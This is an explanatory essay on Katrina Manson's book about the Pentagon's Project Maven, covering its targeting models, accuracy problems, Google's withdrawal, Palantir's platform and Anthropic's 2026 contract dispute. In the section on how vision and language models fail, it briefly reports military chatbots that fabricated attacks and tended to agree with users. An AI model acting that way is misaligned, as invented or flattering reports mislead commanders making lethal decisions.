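# Katrina Manson's "Project Maven" and its account of AI in American warfare

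## The book, its sources and its reviews

*Project Maven: A Marine Colonel, His Team, and the Dawn of AI Warfare*, the first book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, is a history of the United States military's best-known artificial intelligence programme. W. W. Norton published the 416-page book on 24 March 2026. The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence and later, openly, into targeting. The colonel of the subtitle is Drew Cukor, who ran the project from its start until late 2021. The story begins in Afghanistan in 2001 and continues to 2026, but most of it concerns 2016 to 2021, as Holly Cullen notes in *Rules of engagement* (2026), a review for the Australian magazine Inside Story.

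### Why the Pentagon wanted Maven

Maven's publicly stated purpose was narrow. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson gave Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment the example of five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Maven was meant to solve this with computer vision, AI that picks out and labels objects in images or video. One of the team's presentations showed a clip of James Bond riding a motorbike through a market while software labelled whatever came into view (motorbike, vehicle, basket). Each such label is a detection, whether or not it is correct.

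Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, backed Project Maven because he believed that China had spent ten years studying how America fights and was finding ways round its firepower, a concern that had little to do with drone video. Manson told The Wire China that Work thought nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons had kept the United States ahead, and that AI and autonomy would have to come next. By autonomy he meant both a digital system that finds targets and acts as mission control ("autonomy at rest") and drones and other uncrewed machines that carry AI themselves ("autonomy on the move"). Cukor attended the Breakfast Club, a group of senior intelligence and defence officials who met to look for practical ways to keep the country's technological edge, and Work used to drop in.

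Work liked Cukor's idea of using AI on drone footage and asked for a demonstration. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review for the legal site Lawfare, Jakub Kraus retells how a colleague of Cukor's then went to San Francisco and paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. It was crude, but it impressed the people watching, and Work gave formal approval in April 2017.

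One of Manson's larger claims in the book is that surveillance was never the whole aim, and that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to find targets with AI. This is hard to prove from documents because, she told The Wire China, the word "targeting" did not appear even in internal discussions for several years. The founders told her afterwards that they had always had it in mind. Work's talk of autonomy also supports the claim, and Manson told Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press, in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that she could trace the intention "quite robustly". Still, the founders' recollections after the project succeeded are weaker evidence than a memo from 2017 would be.

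The effort produced the Maven Smart System, a software platform built mainly by the data company Palantir, which puts many data feeds and AI detections on one digital map. On NPR's Fresh Air, in *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (2026), Manson compared the display to Google Earth. The platform now also contains large language models (AI trained on text), such as Anthropic's Claude, to process information and speed up paperwork and planning. The platform supports the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The military uses "point of interest" for a possible target that nobody has yet decided to strike. Having a human in the loop means that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

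### Drew Cukor

Manson's book opens a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as American forces moved to seize Kandahar airport. Cukor, an intelligence officer, and a young Marine lugged a computer server that took up a seat on the helicopter. Cukor kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and the links between them in PowerPoint diagrams, and he found the tools useless. An Army artillery officer told Manson, "We've killed more people on Office than you'd ever imagine." The fighting had blown in the windows of the room where Cukor and the Marine set up, and the server was useful only for keeping Cukor warm.

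The book also tells a grimmer story from the same campaign, in which an American team was calling in a strike when their device's battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had reset to its own position, and the missile hit the team. Later, in Afghanistan and Iraq, improvised bombs became the main killer of American troops, and Cukor was infuriated that nobody kept usable records of where the bombs had been. His complaint was about information, and AI became part of it only years later.

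Palantir was involved earlier. Cukor met the company in about 2009, after a junior Marine had sent it some of his papers, and in 2011 he helped bring its software to Afghanistan. By his own account, it had 250 users within eight weeks. The software combined scattered information that might relate to bomb-making, from fingerprints to weather patterns. At one point it showed, from facts already on file, that American forces had raided a single location at least 20 times.

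Cukor concluded that the armed forces undervalued software and that intelligence had to reach the people fighting without passing through a separate intelligence bureaucracy. He also had a low opinion of the part people play in war, telling Manson that they are "materially corrupt, inefficient, and they get tired". The quotation is from her introduction, in a passage that Breaking Defense published as *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*. He thought it would take twenty years to change the American military, and about ten of those remain.

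Cukor was chief of Project Maven, under its director, General Jack Shanahan of the Air Force, who has since retired. Shanahan was a public figure, and Manson had already interviewed him. Cukor led the daily work and, according to Manson, supplied much of the vision, including the idea of the map with clickable white dots.

His most disputed decision was to push barely tested systems into live wars. He argued that AI would improve, and soldiers would learn to trust it, only through use. He told his staff not to break the law, but he was less troubled by breaking policy. They worked very long hours, and his surname became a verb for doing so. On Friday nights he stayed for hours at Palantir while colleagues missed their trains home. Some who hated him at the time now call that period one of the best of their lives. One of the "Mavenites", as Manson calls the team's members, described him to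 her as "a psychopath ... in the best way". The culture could also be ugly. According to Kraus, one job applicant said he wanted to join to reduce the non-American population. The team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered him the job.

The Economist reports in *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026) that the Marine Corps reprimanded Cukor for overseeing a toxic culture within Maven. The magazine prints no response from him. He contests a separate accusation, that he favoured Palantir, and Manson told Hendrix that as far as she understands nobody ever upheld it. In their book *Mobilize*, Shyam Sankar and Madeline Hart dismiss a series of inspector general reports on Cukor as unfounded, but Sankar is Palantir's chief technology officer and Maven helped make the company's fortune, so his word is weak evidence. Cukor never went to work for Palantir, and when Manson met him he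 was leading AI work at the bank J.P. Morgan.

### How Manson reported a secret programme

Maven's budget is classified, and its records have been exempt from freedom of information requests since soon after the 2018 dispute over Google's role in the project. Reporters who wanted its history therefore had to rely on what people told them or on documents that people were willing to show.

Manson spent a dozen years reporting from African countries, where she says she learned to judge how far policy differs from what happens on the ground. She began covering American foreign policy and defence for the Financial Times in 2017 and moved to Bloomberg in 2022. In about 2023 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps gave her an unclassified demonstration of the Maven Smart System for a magazine article. She had not known the system's name when she began researching the article. After it came out, people kept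 telling her that she had to talk to Cukor, but that he would never agree to it. It took her almost a year to get a meeting. He met her in mid-2024 in an emptied office café at the bank and barely let her take notes.

After that, Manson and Cukor spoke every Friday for a year, and he agreed to go on the record. She compares him to a medium-altitude drone, circling from the context down towards the detail, and says he never refused a question. He talked about what he was pursuing and why, but he "never shared operational details", she told The Wire China. She had to learn from others what the software did in Somalia, Afghanistan or Ukraine.

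According to W. W. Norton's page for the book, Manson conducted more than 200 interviews with insiders and opponents of the project. Neal Pollard's review for The Cipher Brief, *Guns Don't Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*, also lists internal documents, emails and notes among her sources. She read a 2017 draft in which Cukor wrote that government should help venture capitalists make money from their investments. The draft supports her account that Maven had a second purpose, which was to tie young American AI companies to the Pentagon before they looked for customers in China. She also found the name of one secret weapons programme in public Navy budget documents, from which it later disappeared.

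The book's four parts are called find, fix, finish and feedback. The first three names are military shorthand for targeting. The fourth part covers ethics, accountability and the law, which Cullen observes come up only occasionally before then. As Pollard says, this order makes a complicated subject easy to follow. It also means that readers spend three parts with the Mavenites before the book gives the legal questions sustained attention.

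The book draws on two older stories for historical perspective. The first is about Jan Bloch, a Polish banker whose work on future war appeared in English in 1899 as *Is War Now Impossible?* Bloch asked whether rifles and other weapons made on an industrial scale would end war, and argued that they would instead bring stalemate, long wars and horror. Manson read Bloch in 1999 and has been thinking about his argument since. The penultimate chapter, "The Winchester House", takes its title from the second story. According to folklore, the widow of the Winchester rifle family kept building and rebuilding her mansion because the spirits of those killed by the gun were haunting her. Cukor's wife, Kirsten, whom Manson interviewed at length, half joked to her husband that she might end up the same way, haunted by dead Russians.

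### The reviews

The reviews were very good. The Economist called the book "one of the most important books on war and technology in many years". The publisher's page also quotes three other reviewers. Fred Kaplan in the New York Times called it "Deeply researched and breezily written", Gideon Lewis-Kraus found it unflaggingly well reported in his New Yorker review, *The Bots of War* (2026), and Lawrence Freedman in Foreign Affairs thought it "well-told and definitive". Publishers choose such lines for their praise, so they are poor evidence of whether those three reviewers had reservations. The Financial Times shortlisted the book for its Business Book of the Year on 6 October, according to *FT announces shortlist for Business Book of the Year* (Roush, 2026). The prize went to Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, about Demis Hassabis and DeepMind, on 2 December, according to Talking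 Biz News' *Mallaby becomes first two-time winner of FT Business Book of the Year*. Each of the five runners-up received £10,000.

The longer reviews are more useful for assessing the book as history. Kraus admires its neutral tone and the way Manson presents conflicting accounts side by side. He finds few comparable books. He names Kaplan's *The Insurgents*, about David Petraeus and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which he considers the closest. Cullen disagrees with the back-cover endorsements that promise a thriller or a warning. She considers the book a work of reportage that needs close attention and is worth the effort.

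Kraus also raises the most serious doubt about the sources. People who run military projects try to control what outsiders learn, so Manson may sometimes have received a curated view. But much in the book makes it hard to believe that the whole account was curated. No press officer would have volunteered the reprimand, the job applicant or the early algorithms that labelled clouds as flying school buses. An admirer of Palantir would not have chosen to mention that a senior commander graded the Maven Smart System C-plus as late as 2023. The team's members also often fought with each other, so they were unlikely to keep to one story.

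The doubt is stronger where the subject is combat, because Manson's informants decided what to release, Cukor released nothing, and no outsider can ask for the underlying records. Her figure of 5,000 targets a day comes from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven and has every reason to think well of it. Manson is usually frank about such limits. When she told Fresh Air about safeguards that supposedly stop military chatbots from urging a commander on, she added that she had not seen them work. Bateman, who worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Maven's early days and had a briefing from the team, provides some support from outside her own sources. He says that the book captures the urgency of the time and the uncertainty about where to begin. His account is good evidence of the atmosphere inside the Pentagon, but not of how the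 algorithms performed in the field.

Pollard, who spent 18 years in American counterterrorism, has a different complaint. He considers the book a definitive history but thinks its story of a maverick against bureaucrats is sometimes too obvious, with visionaries in the field overcoming fossils at headquarters through grit. Other readers came away with the same plot. Jonathan Boff, in The Spectator Australia's *Accelerating the 'kill chain'* (2026), cheerfully retells it as a tale of rugged pioneers and a motley crew. *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, treats Cukor's personality and a bureaucracy that resists change as the book's two main subjects.

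The criticism is fair, and the best evidence for it is in Manson's own reporting. Headquarters helped Maven as well as obstructing it. The second most senior official in the Pentagon wanted it, asked for the demonstration and signed the approval, and the Breakfast Club was made up of the very sort of people the book portrays as stuck in the past. Some of the resistance was also reasonable. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the first algorithms because the software did not help them. Indo-Pacific Command, which would do the fighting in a war with China, was slow to adopt Maven, and Manson told The Wire China that this may have had to do with the contractors and programmes it already had. Manson spent her Fridays for a year with the book's maverick, which probably inclined her towards his view of the Pentagon.

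Pollard's other charge, that the book risks overstating how new Maven is, is less persuasive. He points out that soldiers have used new tools to kill more efficiently since the first club. Manson would hardly dispute this. She begins with Excel and a server, credits the software Palantir had six years before Maven existed, and uses Bloch and the Winchester rifle to recall that people have made large promises for new weapons before. She attributes her most extravagant claim, that Cukor is a leading historical figure in a war that has not happened yet, to nearly everyone connected with the project. Pollard also partly withdraws the charge. He writes that calling Maven mere efficiency would miss what is unsettling in her account, since at such speeds the person who approves a strike may in practice do little more than check the machine's work.

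## How Maven found targets and how well it worked

A computer vision model learns from thousands of pictures in which people have marked the objects. Training adjusts the model until its marks match theirs. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point compares this with the way a small child learns to recognise cars. It adds that such models can work at a larger scale than people, but not necessarily more accurately.

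### From old footage to a working model

Maven's first problem was getting usable footage. The Pentagon had several years of drone video in cupboards, but the team could not get it to work with current systems. Manson told The Wire China that the team had to win permission from different groups to collect new footage, including video from helicopters. The team struggled to get data again later, when it tried to build a model for hunting submarines. According to The Economist's review, *The AI that transformed American warfare*, the Navy wiped the hard drives on its P-8 patrol planes after every mission. The team got the data after some resistance from the Navy, and supplemented it with hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, ports, buoys and other sources.

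Somebody then had to label each image, marking where every object was and what it was. A single model might need 10,000 images, all labelled correctly. The team first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. It then used commercial firms, with mixed results. Labelling mistakes matter because the model learns only from the labelled images. If a labeller overlooks a truck, training teaches the model to ignore trucks like it. Labelling is still an expensive problem. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

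In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat*, Manson said that the first models Maven's developers used had originally learned to recognise wedding cakes, bridal veils and grooms' suits. A model trained on any large set of photographs can already pick out edges, textures and shapes, so developers can retrain it on a new subject with far fewer pictures than they would otherwise need. Those new pictures still limit how well the model can recognise the subject.

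### From a detection to a target

In Maven's first years, soldiers usually saw its detections in the program they already used to watch drone video. The Maven Smart System later put the detections on a shared map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, a yellow box appears on the screen when a model finds a possible target in live drone or satellite video. An analyst then checks the label.

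The platform also brings in other data, including radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources. Before the platform existed, analysts might consult several unconnected systems, and sometimes paper printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor has said that people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it, though he seems to have been expressing frustration rather than reporting measured figures.

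Detection is only an early step in targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) lists the steps that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised with the system. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, discard any that they may not lawfully strike, rank the rest, assign each to a unit that can fire, and fire. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, the user picks a detection and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can propose and rank the options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand.

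The platform's most impressive figure comes from the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, where Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed people who built and used the system and watched one of the exercises, so this is better evidence than a sales pitch. But the exercises used practice targets, and the figure measures efficiency. Much of the gain probably came from joining up the paperwork and the data, which would have helped even if the models had found no targets.

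Large language models came later and do a different job. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the geospatial agency, told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. They can also answer an analyst's questions in ordinary language, help interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes assistants that work through documents and a tool that helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies. Manson told Fresh Air that Claude can help pair weapons with targets and assist with everything needed for approval except the approval itself. She explained to Bateman that the language models do not find targets through computer vision.

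Computer vision models and language models also fail differently. If a computer vision model marks a rock as a building, an analyst can look at the picture and see the rock. A language model can produce a fluent account of something that never happened, and people in the military have complained to Manson about chatbots that fabricated attacks. The military knows that language models tend to make things up and agree with the user, but GZERO Media (2026), drawing on an interview with Manson, reports that it does not yet have sufficient fixes.

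### Somalia, 2017

Work wanted Maven in the field by the end of 2017, and the team barely met that deadline. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people and partly because somebody on the team knew a commander. At a base at Baledogle, the team had to fit the models into computer systems that predated the cloud and had elaborate security rules.

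The boxes on the screen flickered because the model processed each frame of video separately. If it recognised a man in nine frames out of ten, and the video ran at 30 frames a second, the box around him would vanish about three times a second. The software also marked far too many things. The operators, who had to watch the same screen for a living, disconnected it because of these faults, and Manson writes, in a line that Kraus quotes, that it "may as well have been in a closet."

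Maven then sent out someone who understood the job of watching drone video. This person in effect worked for the analysts for free, and gradually persuaded them to try the algorithms again. They worked on details the developers had missed, such as whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob. A blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

The breakthrough came during a live raid, when an algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. That detection could have saved a life. Even the person whose job was to sell Maven to the operators had thought it would never work. But according to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong, and Manson told Hendrix that the software remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

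### Two meanings of accuracy

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, gives a much better figure from the time. It reports that a week into combat trials in the Middle East in December 2017, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. This does not necessarily contradict Kraus, because "accuracy" can mean either the share of real objects that the model finds (recall) or the share of its detections that are correct (precision). If a model marks eight of the ten people in a scene and also marks twelve bushes, it has found 80 per cent of the people, but only 40 per cent of its marks are right.

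The difference becomes very large when a model searches a large and mostly empty area. The Economist reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. If an area of 100 square kilometres held 50 real vehicles and the model found every one, the screen would show 1,000 false marks and 50 true ones. (Only the rate of false detections comes from the book. The other figures are made up for the example.) The model would have perfect recall, but fewer than 5 per cent of its marks would be right. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each mark would need nearly three hours to check them all.

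If the same area held 1,000 vehicles, half the marks would be right, although the model would be no better. A good score on a crowded road is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will do over empty fields. Someone who wanted a flattering number could divide the 100 square kilometres into a million small squares and say the model had classified 99.9 per cent of them correctly.

Developers can reduce false marks by showing only high-confidence detections, but the model will then usually miss more real objects. Analysts can also check a mark against radar or intercepted signals, which is one reason the map may be more useful than the models on it. A single percentage for Maven is therefore nearly meaningless without a definition of what it measures and a description of the test.

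### Afghanistan and the man in the field

Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. The models there marked trees as people and rocks as buildings. They improved, and The Economist gives their later success rate in Afghanistan as 70 per cent, though it is unclear what counted as success.

The best story in Maven's favour is about a drone strike that American forces called off at the last moment because an analyst noticed a man walking across a field. The analyst took 40 seconds to spot him, while Maven took less than one second. Manson told the story on Texas Public Radio as though the software had been running at the time, but according to The Economist the team tested Maven on the same video, apparently afterwards. Neither account says where this happened, although The Economist tells it immediately after a passage about trees and rocks in Afghanistan.

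If it was a later test, an analyst saved the man, not the software. The result is still encouraging, because 39 seconds is a long time when a missile is about to be launched. But one video, chosen because a person had been slow, cannot show that Maven was generally faster or better than people. The number of other things the software marked in those 40 seconds also matters, because a model that marked everything in the field would also have found the man in under a second.

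Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled to judge the algorithms partly because nobody had a baseline for how well people did the same work. Team members also thought it unfair to compare the algorithms with people, since the algorithms were meant to search areas no human team could cover and pass the results to a person for checking. An estimate from Maxar, a satellite company, supports their point about scale. Its chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images.

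But some Mavenites claimed advantages beyond scale. One, who had seen American forces mistakenly attack their own side in 2011, argued to Manson that an algorithm would never have taken the shot. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he said, according to Kraus. But it had been worse in Somalia. To test the general claim, the military would have had to give analysts and models the same unfamiliar footage and the same amount of time, then count what each missed and what each wrongly marked.

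### Jungle, snow and missing turrets

The success rate of models that had worked about 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground and the objects were different. Manson told The Wire China that the rate was sometimes even lower.

A computer vision model that can recognise a truck in a desert may not recognise one in a forest, even though a person generally would. Training rewards the model for using anything that helps it match the labels. If nearly all the trucks in its training pictures are dark shapes on pale sand, the model may learn to rely partly on that contrast. Testing won't reveal this if the test pictures come from the same desert. In a forest, where the contrast is missing, the model may miss the truck or mark a gap between the trees instead.

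Smaller changes can also make an algorithm less accurate. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed one algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they went to the developers, who improved it for different conditions. The corps developed and tested its software in 90-day cycles, which made such repairs possible. Manson calls the tendency of algorithms to become less accurate over time "algorithmic drift". It happens because the weather, the enemy's equipment or the camera changes, and the training pictures no longer resemble what the model has to examine. The phrase can misleadingly suggest that a model wears out with use.

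### Ukraine, 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was Maven's hardest test so far. The models, trained on data from deserts and then from the Philippines, could not pick out Russian tanks in the snow. They also failed to recognise tanks that had lost their turrets, so they could not help identify which ones Ukraine had already destroyed. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent.

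Meanwhile the map was barely usable. Manson told Fresh Air that it often had delays of eight seconds, which the team eventually traced to the network. Data was crossing the Atlantic as many as four times on its way to the screen, and some of it got lost. The delays may have built up because loading one map can take many exchanges with a distant server, and lost data has to be requested again. Distance alone is a poor explanation, since a signal crosses the ocean by cable in well under a tenth of a second. The Army needed better connections to fix this, since retraining the models would not have helped.

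The models needed to be retrained quickly. The Americans collected satellite pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors train the models on them, sometimes overnight. Some people complained about phone calls at two in the morning, while others were glad to be part of it. The team cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. The scores began to recover, though Manson gives no figure. The column had many real vehicles in a small area, which made it convenient for training but must also have made it one of the easiest places to get a good score.

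By May the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing points of interest to the Ukrainians. It often gave an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location for each, and Ukraine decided whether to strike. On some days the corps sent 70 points, Kraus reports, and on its record day it sent 267. The model could still have produced many false detections, because the points sent were not its raw output. No public count shows how many of the 267 were what the Americans thought they were, or how many the Ukrainians struck.

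In one case the Ukrainians hit a target 18 minutes after the Americans had identified it. Trust between the two sides helped. Manson told Fresh Air that an object might look like an ordinary truck based on Ukrainian information, while American information showed that it was a mobile missile launcher. The Americans, Manson said, would then tell the Ukrainians to trust them and hit it. This example supports combining sources more than it supports computer vision, because labeling the object a truck would not have helped.

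American HIMARS rocket launchers arrived that summer, and Ukraine began to strike ammunition stores, fuel depots and command posts far behind the front. In *Command & Deploy*, a review for the Literary Review, David concedes that he and other analysts had credited the rockets without realising that Maven was helping to aim them. A year later an upgraded Maven was helping to find mobile launchers and air-defence radars, and a Ukrainian officer in a position to know told Manson that the effect in those months "was huge". But Ukraine also had the launchers, satellite pictures and American analysts, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would have hit without the AI.

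## Google's withdrawal and the companies that replaced it

Cukor's first choice to build both the AI and the map for Maven was Google, which he regarded as the "global A team", Manson told Hendrix. He most wanted DeepMind, Google's London research laboratory, but it never replied. He then tried Google Brain, another Google research group, also without success. Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing, was looking for customers and took the work.

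Google Cloud was to build computer vision models for drone video, along with what Manson described to Bateman as "a kind of Google Earth for war". An officer would click a white dot on this map, take its coordinates and target whatever was there. The idea was controversial even inside the Maven team. Google left without delivering the map.

### The 2018 protest

Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018, citing anonymous sources. By early April, 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, according to VentureBeat's *Google should listen to its employees*. The number soon passed 4,000. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces the letter's text. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the employees wrote. They wanted Pichai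 to cancel the project and to enforce a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

The signatories thought the work would damage Google's brand and make it harder to hire good people. They also insisted that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology to third parties. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that the military could easily use it to help with those tasks once Google had handed it over.

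Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, had warned colleagues in an email that the contract could be "red meat to the media", Business Insider reports. Li later told the New York Times that it was against her principles to work on anything she thought was meant to weaponise AI. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 200 academics and researchers called on Google to pull out.

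Google decided on 1 June not to renew the contract, according to Neuron Makers' *The week the fight broke into the open*. The podcaster Peter B. Collins quotes Greene's announcement that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The employees won most of what they wanted, but they had asked for immediate cancellation, and Google kept working on the contract until 2019. The promise was also narrower than a ban on warfare technology, since software that finds people in a video is not obviously a weapon.

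### What Maven was for

According to the Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, Maven's official first objective was to automate the processing of what the military collected. Manson says people at the time publicly denied any connection with targeting. General Shanahan hinted at something bigger in November 2017, when he called Maven the "spark that kindles the flame front of artificial intelligence" across the Pentagon (quoted in Allen 2017, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). But his remark could also describe a project that only sorted video.

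Manson found that Project Maven's founders meant to find targets from the start. Their later recollections support this, and so does the map that Cukor wanted from Google, which would show dots with coordinates that somebody could strike. An analyst who is behind on watching video has little need for those. Manson also found that the team was trying from the beginning to put AI on drones and perhaps on missiles.

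Manson calls the protesters' concerns "well-founded", and on the main point she is right. They feared that the military would use Maven to help kill people, and by February 2024 American forces were using it to narrow down some of the 85 targets they struck in Iraq and Syria, as she told Fresh Air. They were also right to see it as a step towards weapons that pick their own targets. But nobody has shown that a detection by one of Google's own models led to a strike. Greene's assurance may have been true of the software Google delivered, but it gave staff a poor idea of what the customer wanted. Google left too early for anyone to learn whether staying would have damaged its brand.

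### What the protest changed

Google's models kept working in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. A start-up called Xnor.ai then maintained them for Maven. Apple bought Xnor.ai in early 2020 and stopped the work, almost two years after Google's employees had wanted the models cancelled. Manson notes that Apple, unlike most of the other large technology companies, has refused this kind of work.

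The protest deprived Cukor of the supplier he most wanted, but Maven could still get computer vision from other companies. Microsoft had been helping since the early days, and Amazon's cloud division also came to provide models. American officers called both companies for better algorithms during the first months of the war in Ukraine. Neither needed Maven's money, but Manson told The Wire China that both saw the project as a stepping stone to a large Pentagon cloud contract.

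The dispute over Maven at Google had a longer effect on how technology companies manage their staff. Several put government work into separate divisions and hired veterans for them, so that employees who objected could work elsewhere. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company also made protest harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

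### The Kabul strike

In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in the strike, but one member of the Maven team blames Google's resistance for the deaths. According to Kraus, the team member wrote on LinkedIn that the ten "would have been alive" if the effort to put AI on drone cameras "had not been delayed".

This can only be right if Google's exit kept Maven off that drone, which the dates make doubtful. Maven spread to more than 60 sites in the year of the protest, Google's models stayed in Afghanistan into the next year, and Microsoft never left. Maven also had many delays unrelated to Google, including those caused by old computer systems, reluctant commanders and Apple's purchase of Xnor.ai.

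The models would also have had to show the crew something that changed the decision, which is more plausible. An Air Force inquiry found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the strike, though only to someone looking carefully, and Maven's models were built to detect people. But the Americans' original mistake was to conclude, after following an aid worker for hours, that he was preparing an attack. A model that labels cars and people could not have identified what he was doing. Better AI might have saved the ten people killed, but there is hardly any evidence that Google's employees caused their deaths.

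A Google engineer who opposed the contract told Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus thinks this complaint is easy to dispute if taken literally, because AI can quickly spot civilians whom people miss, but he accepts that nobody knows whether automation reduces civilian deaths overall. The LinkedIn post does explain how AI would save lives, but it would be much more persuasive if somebody had run Maven's 2021 models on the Kabul video and published what the models marked.

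### How Palantir got the map

After Google's decision, Cukor rang Aki Jain, one of Palantir's early engineers, and flew out to see him. He sketched a ten-year plan and asked Palantir to build the map. The company was reluctant because its business was analysing data, and it did not want to make a pretty screen for other people's analysis. It also doubted that AI would be much use. Jain told Manson that Cukor changed his mind.

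Palantir had good reason to listen. In 2016 it had sued the Army for access to a contract, which made it enemies, and some people told Manson that it was losing its place at the Pentagon, though others contest this. Over six months it built a pilot version of the map in competition with several other organisations. Cukor had also brought in Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory to work on a platform. Some competitors dropped out, and Palantir largely won. The work paid little at first, but one Mavenite told Manson that it "brought Palantir back to life".

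Cukor firmly denies that he favoured Palantir in the contest, and says he simply believed in its technology. Manson thinks he always expected Palantir to win. Cukor also advised the company on its manners, telling it that officials found it arrogant. Jain then went round the Pentagon on what he called a listening tour, though others called it an apology tour.

All this shows a strong preference, and a rival could reasonably have felt that the result was settled in advance, but it does not show corruption. Nobody upheld the accusation, Cukor never took a job at Palantir, and an official may prefer a product he has seen work. The competing prototypes' test results would be the best evidence of whether the strongest one won.

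### Dependence on one supplier

More than fifty companies contribute to the Maven Smart System, but Palantir makes the platform their work appears on. Bateman worries that a supplier the Pentagon cannot replace may raise its prices or stop improving its product. Several people in the military told Manson that they would switch if something better came along. Another said that eventually you have to "pick a horse and ride it". By contrast, the Pentagon divided its cloud computing work among four companies after a fight over giving it to one.

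Switching away from Palantir is becoming harder. In May 2024 the company won a five-year contract to extend the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, as Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. A year later the platform had more than 20,000 users, and the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion. CSIS estimates that the number of users has since reached about 80,000, but this estimate relies on Palantir's claim that users double every six months. By September 2026 the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Any replacement for Palantir would also have to do what those systems did.

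Palantir is finding other customers. NATO bought a version of the platform in 2025. In December 2026 Poland agreed to spend $300 million on Palantir's software for every branch of its armed forces (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*).

The Pentagon has also decided to keep Maven permanently. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, who now has Robert Work's old job as deputy secretary, wrote in a memo that the platform would become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Manson expected the change by September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon completed it by then. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network, but Congress has to approve the money.

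### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A new dispute broke out too late for Manson's book to cover. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

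Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Contractors also had to stop using it in their Pentagon work.

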